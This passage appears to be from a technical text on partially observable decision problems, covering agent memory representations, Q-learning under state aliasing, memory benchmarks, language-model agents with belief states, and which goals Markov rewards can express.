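The usual alternatives to a belief state differ in what they can retain.

| Memory | What it can retain | Is it an information state? |
|---|---|---|
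| Window | everything from the last m steps and nothing older | only if older events add nothing to the predictions |
| Finite-state controller | a limited number of distinctions, for any length of time | sometimes |
| Predictive state | whatever affects the probabilities of future observations | yes, if the observations include the reward |
| Recurrent vector | whatever its update rule preserves | not in general |

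A window is the easiest to build and needs no model. It works well when old observations soon stop affecting the belief, as they do for a robot that keeps passing landmarks.

Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999) point out in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* that a finite-state controller can store an event from arbitrarily far in the past, but only a limited number of events. A controller for the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.75 needs five memory states, one for each of the five plans in Hahsler and Kamalzadeh's solution.

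A designer who has the model can easily compute such a controller's exact return, though the agent doesn't need it to run the controller. The memory state and hidden state together form a Markov chain, so the designer can solve a system of linear equations, with one equation for each pair of states. The tiger controller has ten pairs, and solving its equations gives the ten returns in the table of five plans.

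Finding a good controller is harder. Meuleau and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The running time of their methods increases quickly with the number of memory states but more slowly with the number of hidden states, so they recommend these methods for large problems in which a fairly simple policy does well.

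A predictive state takes a different approach and describes only what the agent could observe. In the tiger problem, let q be the probability that the agent will hear the tiger on the left if it listens now. This equals 0.15 + 0.7p, so q and p determine each other. The agent can update q without using p:

- after a sound from the left, q′ = 1 − 0.1275/q;
- after a sound from the right, q′ = 0.1275/(1 − q).

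The constant 0.1275, or 0.85 × 0.15, is the probability that two listens produce "right" and then "left". It is the same wherever the tiger is, so the agent can estimate it by counting how often that sequence occurs. Starting from 0.5, two sounds from the left raise q to 0.745 and then to 0.829, which correspond to p = 0.85 and p = 0.97. The expected reward for opening either door is a linear function of q, so an agent that uses q can plan as well as one that uses p. An observer could not tell from their behaviour which agent has beliefs about a tiger and which only predicts sounds.

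In a POMDP with n hidden states, n well-chosen predictions are always enough. The probability of any future sequence of observations, given the actions, is a weighted sum of the n probabilities in the belief. So at most n such predictions can be linearly independent, and all the others can be calculated from them. Because predictive states cover every observation, they can contain more than the agent needs, such as forecasts about the television. They could also miss a hidden fact that affects only the reward, unless the agent observes the reward. Mahajan judges that they have good theoretical guarantees but are difficult to scale.

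A recurrent vector can in principle imitate a window, a controller or a belief if the network has the right weights, but its form does not ensure that it will. Subramanian and colleagues report that methods with recurrent networks perform well on benchmarks but lack guarantees like the bound above. The next section covers how to train these networks.

### A cue at the entrance to a maze

The T-maze is a standard test of memory that Bakker introduced in 2001. An agent starts at the entrance to a corridor, where a cue shows whether the goal will be up or down at the far end. It then passes through identical cells to a junction, which it can recognise. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn −1. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) analyses a version in which the corridor has 2n cells, there is no discounting, and the agent can also stay where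 it is.

The junction looks the same for either goal. If the two goals are equally likely, an agent whose choice depends only on the current observation therefore turns the correct way half the time, for an average return of 0. Tossing a coin at the junction does not improve this average.

An agent with a window of past observations succeeds only if the window still contains the cue when the agent reaches the junction. With ten cells, the cue is at least eleven steps old by then. An agent whose window covers the last eleven steps can solve this maze, but it fails if the maze is one cell longer.

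A controller needs only one stored bit. The agent sets the bit at the entrance, keeps it unchanged in the corridor and uses it to choose the turn at the junction. This earns a reward of 1 in a corridor of any length.

The bit and the current observation do not form an information state. In the corridor, the agent cannot tell from them whether the next cell is the junction, but it could tell from the full history by counting its steps. Any single probability that a designer assigns to reaching the junction on the next step will be wrong by at least one half in some cell. With a discount added, the bound from the previous section would therefore allow for a loss, but the agent loses nothing because moving right is the best action throughout the corridor. The two conditions are sufficient for optimal action but not necessary, because they require correct predictions even where a better prediction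 would not change what the agent does.

#### Storing the cue outside the memory

An agent whose window records its own actions can use them to store the cue, so the window can be shorter than the corridor. Sinha and colleagues state that it must be longer even in this case, which is too strong. Suppose the agent remembers only its last two actions and the current observation. If the goal is up, it moves right at every step. If the goal is down, it alternates between staying and moving right. Its last two actions are enough to continue either pattern. At the junction, it turns down if one of them was "stay" and up otherwise. Without discounting, the extra steps do not reduce its return, which is 1 however long the corridor is.

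Sinha and colleagues give a solution in which the agent keeps no record of its actions and has only the current observation and a clock that repeats every three steps. The agent sets off at once if the goal is up and waits one step at the entrance if the goal is down. In the corridor it moves right on two steps out of every three and stays put on the other. It reaches the junction at a different point in the clock's cycle depending on the goal, so it can use the clock to choose which way to turn.

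Halfway along the corridor, this agent's internal state is the same for both goals, because the observation and the clock are the same. Its position differs, but it cannot see its position. Someone who examined only the internal state would wrongly conclude that the agent had forgotten the cue. This qualifies the claim that a competent agent must carry certain information inside itself, because part of that information can be stored in the environment even when the task requires it.

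### When a clock or a coin helps

If the memory is an information state, some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic. Sinha and Mahajan show with two examples that neither property is guaranteed with other memories.

The first has an endless row of cells numbered from 1. The agent starts in cell 1 and has two actions, 0 and 1. Action 0 is correct in cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 and so on, with gaps growing by one each time, and action 1 is correct everywhere else. A correct action earns 1 and moves the agent one cell to the right. A wrong action earns −1 and sends it back to cell 1. The agent sees only whether its cell number is odd or even, and its memory contains nothing else.

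There are four stationary deterministic policies:

| Action in odd cells | Action in even cells | What happens | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 (two policies) | always wrong in cell 1 | −10 |
| 0 | 1 | right in cell 1, wrong in cell 2, then again | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | right in cells 1 and 2, wrong in cell 3, then again | 4.02 |

The best stationary deterministic policy has a return of (1 + γ − γ²)/(1 − γ³), which is about 4.02. It cannot always act correctly, because cells 1 and 3 look the same but require different actions. A time-varying policy can ignore its observations and follow a fixed schedule of actions, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on. This policy always acts correctly and earns 10, the highest possible return. Sinha and colleagues searched the stationary random policies by simulation and found almost no improvement on 4.02.

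The complete schedule never repeats, so a finite clock cannot reproduce it. Sinha and colleagues therefore computed the best return for policies that repeat after L steps and still use the odd-or-even observation:

| L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best return | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

A longer period L can make the agent do worse. A policy that repeats every three steps does not in general repeat every four, so the agent loses some options when L goes from 3 to 4. Going from 3 to 6 cannot make the agent do worse, because any policy that repeats every three steps also repeats every six.

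A clock reading counts as internal state in the broad sense, because the agent carries it from one step to the next. Sinha and colleagues describe time-variation as fundamentally different from added memory, which is true in that a clock stores nothing about observations. But they acknowledge that one can add the position in the cycle to the agent's memory and treat the policy as stationary. The example therefore shows that a little more memory helps, and that the useful addition may be the time instead of a longer record of observations.

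The second example has three hidden states and only one observation. Action 0 has a reward of −1, 0 or 2, depending on the state, and action 1 has a reward of −0.5 in every state. The agent starts in the state where action 0 has a reward of −1. Because the observation is always the same, there are only two stationary deterministic policies. An agent that always takes action 1 gets a return of −5 at γ = 0.9. The best stationary policy takes action 1 with probability of about 0.39 and does better than either deterministic policy.

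Both effects go back to *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994), which presented the world in Spaan's example. In this world of two identical-looking states, tossing a coin is better than repeating one action, and alternating is better still. Singh and colleagues use the example to show that performance need not decline gradually as an environment departs from full observability. If the agent earns R for changing state and −R otherwise, confusing just two states lowers its discounted return by 2γR/(1 − γ), which can be arbitrarily large.

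The loss grows with R, so its size is better judged against the range of possible returns, which runs from −R/(1 − γ) to R/(1 − γ). The loss is a fraction γ of that range, or 90% when γ = 0.9, so it is severe whatever the value of R.

Singh and colleagues also found that when states are hidden, there can be no single best stationary policy. An MDP has a policy that is best from every state, but in one of their examples with hidden states, making an action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another, so no stationary policy is best for both. Ranking the policies then requires weighting the observations, for instance by fixing a distribution over starting states.

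#### Why randomness helps only some agents

Sinha and Mahajan prove that randomness has no advantage if the policy can vary freely over time, whatever memory it uses. Such a policy uses its rule for each step only once in a run. If that rule is random, the expected return is an average over the actions it might choose, and at least one of those actions does at least as well as the average. This argument fails for a stationary policy because it uses the same rule at every step, and changing one probability can therefore affect many steps.

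In the two-state world, a coin therefore helps an agent that must apply the same rule at every step, but an agent with a clock can alternate instead. An agent with perfect recall never needs to randomise either. Whether a rational agent can gain by randomising thus depends on what it can remember. The same dependence matters in the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about a forgetful agent discussed in a later section.

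#### Planning without an information state

Backward planning, the method used to prove the theorem about information states, also breaks down. In the row of cells, a planner working backwards would need to know the value of being in an odd cell. That value depends on whether the agent is in cell 1 or cell 3, which depends on its earlier choices, so the planner cannot settle the later choices first. Mahajan compares the agent at different times to a team of separate decision makers, each of whom lacks some information that earlier members had.

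Sinha and Mahajan describe a way to plan for such a team. A designer who knows the model chooses all the rules in advance. After each rule, the designer calculates the probability of every combination of hidden state and memory value. This distribution is an information state for the designer, who can therefore find the best time-varying policy by working backwards over all such distributions. The designer's calculation may be very large, but the agent only has to follow the resulting rules, so it can act optimally for its memory without representing any probabilities.

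## Learning to act with memory when the model is unknown

The Bayes filter needs the probabilities in T and O, so an agent that lacks those tables cannot compute a belief state. In the tiger problem, a learner that does not know how often it mishears cannot turn two sounds from the left into a probability of 0.97. It also cannot measure its error rate by listening alone, because it gets evidence about the tiger's position only when it opens a door and receives the reward.

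More data would not fully determine the hidden states, because models with different hidden states can produce the same observations and rewards. Suppose we add to the model whether the tiger is awake or asleep, which affects nothing else. The new model has four states instead of two and fits the data equally well. Data can determine the probabilities of future observations, but the learner must choose which hidden states to use.

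Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through trial and error, usually avoids the need for a known model. In the common approach, described by Sinha and Mahajan, the agent updates its memory by a rule that uses no model and learns a policy that maps that memory to actions.

### Four substitutes for the filter

The simplest substitute is frame stacking, where the agent keeps a window of recent observations. Researchers who train agents on Atari video games usually treat four consecutive frames as the full state, because one frame does not show how fast anything is moving. The designer decides in advance what the agent remembers, and the agent learns only the policy.

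A recurrent network or a transformer can learn from the reward what to remember. The recurrent network updates a vector at each step, while the transformer reads a fixed stretch of past inputs together and uses learned weights to determine how much each one matters. A variant called Transformer-XL also stores its internal results from the previous stretch, so it can use information from further back.

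A latent world model compresses the history into a vector and learns to predict what follows from it, including the reward. Systems in the Dreamer family then train the policy on sequences that the model generates. Training favours vectors that predict well, but it does not require them to be probability distributions over the true hidden states.

In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) starts from the POMDP and states that competent behaviour requires an internal belief over possible states. The agent that alternates between two actions is a counterexample to this claim if it is meant to cover every competent agent.

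Researchers also disagree about what a world model should predict. According to the team, Yann LeCun thinks reconstructing every pixel wastes capacity on irrelevant detail. The team agrees that exact reconstruction should not be the goal, but considers reconstruction a good way to see what the compressed vector has lost.

The fourth substitute adds an auxiliary loss, an extra quantity for training to reduce, to one of the other learners. Sinha and Mahajan describe a loss of the form

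λε² + (1 − λ)δ²,

where ε and δ are the errors in predicting the reward and the memory's own next value, and λ sets their relative weight. They report that this loss significantly improved recurrent learners in the larger and more complicated tasks of MiniGrid, a collection of grid-world puzzles. In Q-learning, the ordinary training signal already includes the reward, and some researchers therefore drop the first term.

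### One training step of a recurrent learner

In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a recurrent network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. One of their tasks is a T-maze with ten corridor cells, where the correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong turn earns −0.1. One round of training with their default settings goes as follows.

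1. The current policy runs in four copies of the maze for 128 steps each, and the program records what happens.
2. A second output of the network, called the critic, estimates the return from the memory. The program calculates each action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the critic estimated.
3. The program adjusts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. PPO discourages changes of more than 20% in an action's probability.
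4. To find out how each weight affected an action, the program works backwards through the earlier steps of the network. This is called backpropagation through time.

The agent is rewarded for remembering the cue only at the last step. In a simple example, the network's memory is a single number m. The cue c is 1 for up and −1 for down, and at the entrance the network stores m = uc. It multiplies m by w on each of the eleven moves to the junction. The agent then goes up with a probability that rises with vm and equals one half when vm is zero. Training adjusts the weights u, v and w.

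At first the weights are small, so the agent turns up about half the time and a good critic estimates 1.95 at the junction, the average of 4 and −0.1. A correct turn then has an advantage of 2.05 and a wrong turn −2.05. If the turn probability is a logistic function of vm, the update changes u in proportion to

2.05 × ½ × v × w¹¹.

The signs cancel, so the result is the same for all four combinations of cue and turn. The weight that stored the cue therefore receives credit for a reward that arrives eleven steps later.

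The amount of credit depends on v, which measures how strongly the memory affects the turn. If v is zero, the agent ignores its memory, and the policy's update does not teach it to store anything. If u is zero, there is nothing in memory to read, so v receives no credit. Networks start with random weights, so u and v usually both start slightly away from zero and can grow together.

Credit also depends on how long the memory lasts. About 31% of the signal survives eleven steps when w = 0.9, but less than 0.05% survives when w = 0.5. Tao and colleagues use a gated recurrent unit, a network that can learn to keep a stored value almost unchanged, which has the same effect as keeping w close to 1.

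The critic's learning signal can also train the network to store the cue. If the agent always turns upward, the cue predicts whether it will succeed, so storing the cue improves the critic's estimates before the policy uses it.

Backpropagation stops at the beginning of each recorded stretch. If the agent sees the cue in one stretch and turns in the next, it can still use the stored cue, but the update for the turn cannot change how the network stored it. In a corridor of more than 128 cells, the cue and the turn never fall in the same stretch, so the reward for the turn does not directly train the agent to store the cue for that long, although it could do so.

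### What Q-learning learns when states look alike

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated returns Q(z, a) for each memory value and action. After each step it makes the update

Q(z, a) ← Q(z, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′) − Q(z, a)],

where α is the learning rate. In an MDP, with suitable learning rates, the table converges to the optimal values whatever policy collects the data, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

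With an aliased memory, the result depends on the behaviour policy, the policy that collects the data. Sinha and colleagues prove that under standard conditions the table still converges, but to the values of an averaged process. In this process, the reward for action a at memory value z is the average of r(s, a) over the hidden states s, weighted by how often each occurs with z under the behaviour policy. The transition probabilities are averaged in the same way.

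Q-learning without memory can fail badly in the world with two identical-looking states. Suppose the learner takes a₁ 80% of the time while it collects data. Because a₁ always leads to the second state, the learner is there 80% of the time. Taking a₂ earns 1 in the second state and −1 in the first, so the average reward for a₂ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning assigns a₂ a return of 6 and a₁ a return of 4.8, so the learned policy is to take a₂ forever. The true return of that policy is −8 at best.

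The table accurately describes the hidden states that the behaviour policy produced. But an agent that follows the recommendation changes how often those states occur, so the averages no longer apply, and more data would not correct the error.

#### Adding a clock to Q-learning

Sinha and colleagues propose using L tables, one for each position in a repeating cycle of L steps. They update each table towards the next one in the cycle, and the behaviour policy also repeats every L steps.

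Suppose the learner in the two-state world keeps one table for even steps and another for odd steps, and takes a₁ 80% of the time on even steps and 20% on odd steps. Before an even step it is in the first state 80% of the time, so a₁ has the higher average reward on even steps, while a₂ has the higher average reward on odd steps. The learned policy therefore alternates between the two actions, which earns at least 8. If the learner instead takes a₁ 80% of the time on every step, a₂ has the higher average reward in both tables, so the clock does not help.

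Sinha and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a world with six hidden states and two observations. The agent's memory was its current observation. One behaviour policy chose actions by tossing a fair coin, and two others favoured a particular action after each observation by 80 to 20. In the version with two tables, these preferences reversed at every step. The table gives the returns of the learned policies at γ = 0.9.

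| | Best deterministic policy of this kind | First 80–20 behaviour | Fair coin | Opposite 80–20 behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One table | 2.633 | 0.0 | 1.064 | 2.633 |
| Two tables | 6.793 | 6.793 | 1.064 | 0.532 |

A learner with two tables can find a much better policy than a learner with one, but it can also do worse if its behaviour policy is poor. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out what makes a good periodic behaviour policy. More tables also require more data, because the learner updates each one only once every L steps. The proof covers only tables learned under a fixed behaviour policy, so it does not apply to neural networks or to the common practice of mostly following the current best policy while occasionally trying other actions.

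Q-learning produces a deterministic policy, even where a random one would do better. Actor-critic methods, such as PPO, can learn random policies. However, Sinha and Mahajan point out that the critic's values also describe an averaged process, so these methods are not guaranteed to reach even a local optimum of the true return. Regularisation changes the objective so that Q-learning can produce a random policy. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) studies the convergence of this version.

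### Testing whether memory matters

An agent may score low on a partially observable task because its memory is poor or because it failed to learn for other reasons. Tao and colleagues therefore compare it with two other agents, one that sees only the current observation and one that sees the true state or something close to it. They call a task "memory improvable" if the second of these outperforms the first when other factors are roughly equal. In their T-maze, without discounting, a memoryless agent averages 1.95 and an agent that always sees the cue can earn 4.

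Varying the corridor's length gives evidence about how the agent remembers the cue. If its return collapses when the corridor becomes longer than its window, it was relying on the window. If its return stays high at every length, it must be carrying the cue, though perhaps in its position or timing rather than in its memory vector. An experimenter can check this by erasing the memory vector halfway along the corridor and seeing whether the agent still turns correctly.

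These comparisons are easy to get wrong. In tests with simulated walking robots, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents that saw only positions often scored higher than memoryless agents that saw the full state. The memoryless agents had more information, so something else, such as the type of network, must have caused their lower scores. Scores also changed with the width of the network and the number of copies running in parallel. The three agents should therefore be as similar as possible except in their information.

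An agent that sees the true state can also set a standard that an agent relying on memory cannot reach. In the game Battleship, an agent that sees the enemy's ships never misses, but an agent that only remembers its past shots cannot know at the start where all the ships are. A fairer comparison is with an agent that has a complete record of its hits and misses.

#### The POBAX benchmark

POPGym, a 2023 memory benchmark, included tasks such as repeating a shuffled deck of 52 cards in reverse order. Its results suggested that memory did not help in Battleship. Tao and colleagues attribute such findings to small differences in testing and to settings that researchers had not tuned for each task. Their later benchmark, POBAX, covers more kinds of hidden information.

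| Task | What the agent cannot see | Better-informed agent |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze | the cue, after the first cell | always sees the cue |
| RockSample, with 11 or 15 rocks | which rocks are good | sees its latest reading for every rock |
| Battleship on a 10 × 10 board | the ships and most of its past shots | follows an optimal policy based on beliefs |
| Two simulated robots, from velocities | the positions of their joints | sees the full state |
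| Two mazes | everything outside a 3 × 2 view | sees the full state |
| Two simulated robots, from single images | speeds and hidden body parts | sees the full state |
| Crafter, a survival game | its inventory and distant surroundings | sees its inventory |

Tao and colleagues tested recurrent PPO, a version with an auxiliary loss called λ-discrepancy, and PPO with Transformer-XL, running each learner 30 times per task. The λ-discrepancy is the difference between two estimates of return that should agree when the memory is adequate. All three learners did better than the memoryless agent and worse than the better-informed one. A third maze was left out as too difficult, partly because its rewards were rare and hard to find.

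The learners benefited from having more than the current observation, but some of that gain may not have required learning what to remember. Tao and colleagues added the last action to the input of the three learners with memory, and in the two-state world the last action alone is enough to choose correctly. A memoryless agent that also received its last action would be a stricter comparison.

### Language-model agents with explicit beliefs

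An agent built on a language model usually keeps a transcript of its actions and observations and reads it before each new action. As long as the transcript fits into the model's input, the agent has its whole history. A belief state calculated from that history adds no evidence about what happened, but it can still help, because the separate program that calculates it may use a model of the environment that the language model lacks or applies badly.

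*CoEx* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) replaces the transcript with organised notes. One language model plans subgoals, and another carries out each one in at most 35 steps. Program code records facts such as the agent's location and the objects it has found. After each subgoal, a language model checks the outcome and writes down what the agent has learned. In the text adventure *Zork1*, for example, the notes include a list of the rooms the agent has visited and the lesson that an error when going north may mean a dead end.

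Kim and Hwang call these notes a belief state, but the notes contain no probability distribution, so they are a more general kind of internal state. If the remark about the dead end is wrong, no rule determines how much new evidence should lower the agent's confidence in it. Kim and Hwang report better results than existing agents on household tasks, formal planning problems and text adventures. The system also changes how the agent plans and explores, so we can't tell from its overall advantage how much the notes contribute.

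Chattopadhayay and Halder isolate the memory more carefully with their Belief-State Engine, which replaces the transcript with a Bayes filter's output. They point out that a language model may act differently after two histories that lead to the same belief but read differently. Their comparison includes agents that reason over the transcript and one that describes its uncertainty in words. The comparison with this last agent matters most because it tests whether an agent needs calculated probabilities or only a reminder to keep track of what it doesn't know.

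The higher reported returns come from the filter's correct model of the environment as well as its use of probabilities. In an unfamiliar environment, a designer would first have to obtain such a model.

#### Asking a language model to write the POMDP

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) presents Pinductor, a system that uses a language model to write the missing POMDP model as a program.

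1. The language model receives a task description, ten recorded runs and a list of the variables that make up states, actions and observations. It writes code for the starting distribution, the transitions, the observations and the rewards.
2. A particle filter runs each candidate program on the recorded runs and scores how well it accounts for the observations.
3. The language model receives the score and examples of errors, and revises the code.
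4. A planner acts with one of the best programs, and the new runs become further data.

The learner is never given the hidden states, even after a run has ended. Six and colleagues report that it still matched an earlier system that was given them after each run. It was also competitive with DreamerV3 and a recurrent PPO learner that had 330 times as many episodes. The tests covered five MiniGrid tasks, a block-stacking task and three difficulty levels of Minesweeper.

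This comparison includes only experience in the test environment. The language model also uses knowledge from its earlier training, and performance fell when Six and colleagues withheld meaningful information about the environment. They also chose the ten runs to cover informative parts of each task. They supplied the list of state variables, so the system does not have to work out what kinds of hidden state the world contains, which is part of the problem for a learner that starts with nothing.

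The score has a weakness of its own. For each observation o it adds

E[log O(o | s, a)], with s drawn from the belief after the filter has used o.

A program's score therefore drops little when it predicts poorly, as long as some of its particles fit the observation afterwards. For example, a program for the tiger problem might assume that the tiger moves to a random door before every sound and that the agent always hears correctly. After each sound, the filter keeps the particles that match it, so this program can score as well as the true model. A planner that used it would open a door after a single sound, which loses 6.5 on average in the real problem. The mistake would show up in the rewards, and Pinductor reports reward errors to the language model, but outside Minesweeper these errors do not count towards the score.

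## Deciding what the agent's goal is defined over

In the models so far, the reward depends on the hidden state and the action at each step. A modeller could instead assign value to the agent's observations, the final state, or the whole course of events. This choice determines which behaviour is optimal and whether we can infer anything about how an agent will act from the claim that it maximises utility.

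### States, observations, endings and histories

| What the goal values | A goal it can express | A goal it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state and action at each step | avoid the door with the tiger | give a patient one pill a day, at either of two times |
| Observation and action at each step | keep the sensor reading "door" | stay beside a door even when the sensor is faulty |
| Final state only | have a sound bridge at the end of the year | keep the bridge open every day, unless the final state records closures |
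| Whole history | any rule about order, timing or repetition | differences that leave no trace in the observations or actions |

As long as the agent's model is correct, a modeller can turn a goal about hidden states into one about histories by replacing the reward with its expected value under the agent's belief. This expected reward depends only on the history and the action.

An agent can do well by one goal and badly by the other when its model is wrong. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem develops a hearing fault and always hears the tiger on the left. It soon becomes nearly certain that the tiger is there and opens the right-hand door. The reward it calculates from its history is high, but given the tiger's true position, it loses 45 on average each time it opens a door.

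In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) distinguish subjective goals from objective ones. With a subjective goal, the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. With an objective goal, the preferences belong to someone else, such as the designer, who sends the agent the reward and may observe more than the agent does.

An agent that plans with a correct model does not need such a signal, because it can use the expected reward instead. The Q-learning and PPO learners in the previous section need one during training, but the trained policy can run without it unless the reward is one of its inputs.

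### Tasks that no step-by-step reward expresses

A Markov reward depends only on the agent's most recent step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey with such a reward when the agent sees the state. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In their simplest example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable.

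Suppose a care robot must give a patient one pill a day, in the morning or in the evening, and the state is only the time of day. Let M be the total discounted reward that the robot gains by giving all the morning pills instead of withholding them, and let E be the same for the evening pills. Giving both gains the robot M + E over giving none. Both single-dose policies must beat giving none, so M and E are positive. But then M + E is larger than either, and the best policy is a double dose.

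*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the optimal set in an MDP if and only if each state has a set of best actions and the policies are all those that use only best actions. Any policy that combines the actions of two optimal policies is therefore optimal too. Similarly, if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then so is always playing rock, so no Markov reward can make the random policy the only optimal one. These results apply to agents that see the state. When the state is hidden and the agent has no memory, a Markov reward can favour a random policy, as in the earlier example with three hidden states.

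Inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also found a polynomial-time algorithm that returns a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses a linear program to search for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and these neighbouring policies worse. However, the designer has to know the environment, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

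### When reward does capture a preference

Bowling and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. They start from an agent's preferences between probability distributions over histories, and ask when a sum of rewards reproduces them. Four of their conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- *Completeness*: of any two distributions, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
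- *Transitivity*: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does after someone mixes each with the same chance of C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms guarantee a utility u for each history, such that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected utility. They do not guarantee that u is a sum of Markov rewards. For that, Bowling and colleagues add temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for a first step t followed by A. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

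u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

A first step can therefore weaken a preference about what follows, but cannot reverse it. A Markov reward r with u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) exists if and only if all five axioms hold.

The care robot's task violates the fifth axiom because an evening without a pill is better than an evening with one if there was a pill that morning, and worse if there was not.

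Each of the other axioms rules out goals that someone might defend. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that reward maximisation excludes goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure. For example, an agent might have no preference between justice and mercy without finding them equally good.

Miura (2023) shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several rewards together can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. For example, one reward could count the pills given and another the pills withheld, with a minimum required for each. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra power requires giving up at least one axiom.

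Bowling and colleagues' treatment of risk needs a correction. They describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Suppose the agent scores a plan by the average total payment minus three times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 scores 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first payment scores 1, because the total is always 1, but the agent must remember the first payment to do this. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and resolve it by adding the payment to the state.

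That works for this choice, but a variance penalty also violates independence, and adding memory can't fix that. The same agent prefers a certain 1 to a coin toss between 1 and 2. If both options are changed to give 10 half the time, the agent prefers the one with the coin toss, because it now has both a higher average and a lower variance.

### The cliff walk

Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from step to step, but most reinforcement learning uses a fixed discount. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) shows that this is a further restriction. In the paper's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a low, a middle and a high path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. The table below lists the utilities Pitis assigns and, in the last column, the values in an MDP with one state per path and a fixed discount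 of 0.9.

| Plan | Assigned utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle and jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start in the middle, walk one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| Start high and jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, walk one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay high for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Stay in the middle for ever | 0 | −20 |

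The utilities of the plans that end on the low path determine the rewards. Adding one step along the middle path to the start of a plan worth 80 gives a plan worth 70, so the step's reward is 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Repeating this step forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Similarly, a step along the high path has a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and repeating it forever is worth −30. The MDP therefore ranks the middle path above the high one, although their assigned utilities are 0 for the middle path and 50 for the high path.

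No other fixed discount removes the conflict. The two rewards differ by (70 − 80γ) − (60 − 70γ) = 10(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path is always worth exactly 10 more than staying on the high path. The conflict disappears if the discount can depend on the path. With a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 for each step along the high path, staying there is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. With a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 for each step along the middle path, staying there is worth 0.

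Pitis also proves that a fixed-discount MDP can always reproduce the best policy and its value. The errors affect only the ranking of inferior plans, so they matter to an agent that cannot find or carry out the best plan. If that agent had to choose between following the middle path forever and following the high path forever, it would take the worse one.

### Adding memory to the state

The designer can express the care robot's task by having the evening state record whether the patient has had a pill. The designer can then subtract 1 for a second dose and 1 for a day without any. This adds one bit to the model, but the robot needs no memory to succeed, because it can give the pill every morning. So a designer may have to include a record of past events in the model to state a goal, even if the agent can achieve that goal without remembering them.

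In the extreme case, the state contains the whole history. The reward for step t after history h can then be u(h·t) − u(h), the change in utility from that step. Over a run, these changes add up to the utility of the complete history, so the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to guarantee that such a reward exists. But there are so many possible histories that a learner would hardly ever see the same state twice, and Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent may be unable to compute this reward.

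Some goals need much less. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers an agent that values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and the agent discounts play by 0.5 a day. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount of 0.9. If the agent adds the two values, its plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Value today |
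|---|---|
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

The agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. The next day it makes the same calculation, plays again, and ends up with the worst plan in the table. To avoid this, it can store one weight per objective and multiply each weight by that objective's discount every day. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Playing once more is then worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, and working is worth 2.70, so the agent works as planned.

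The same device lets an agent on the cliff use a fixed discount of 0.9, if it remembers how far its own accumulated discount differs from 0.9ᵗ. Pitis points out that perfect consistency has a drawback when preferences change, because the agent must follow its first-day preferences on every later day.

### Any policy maximises some utility

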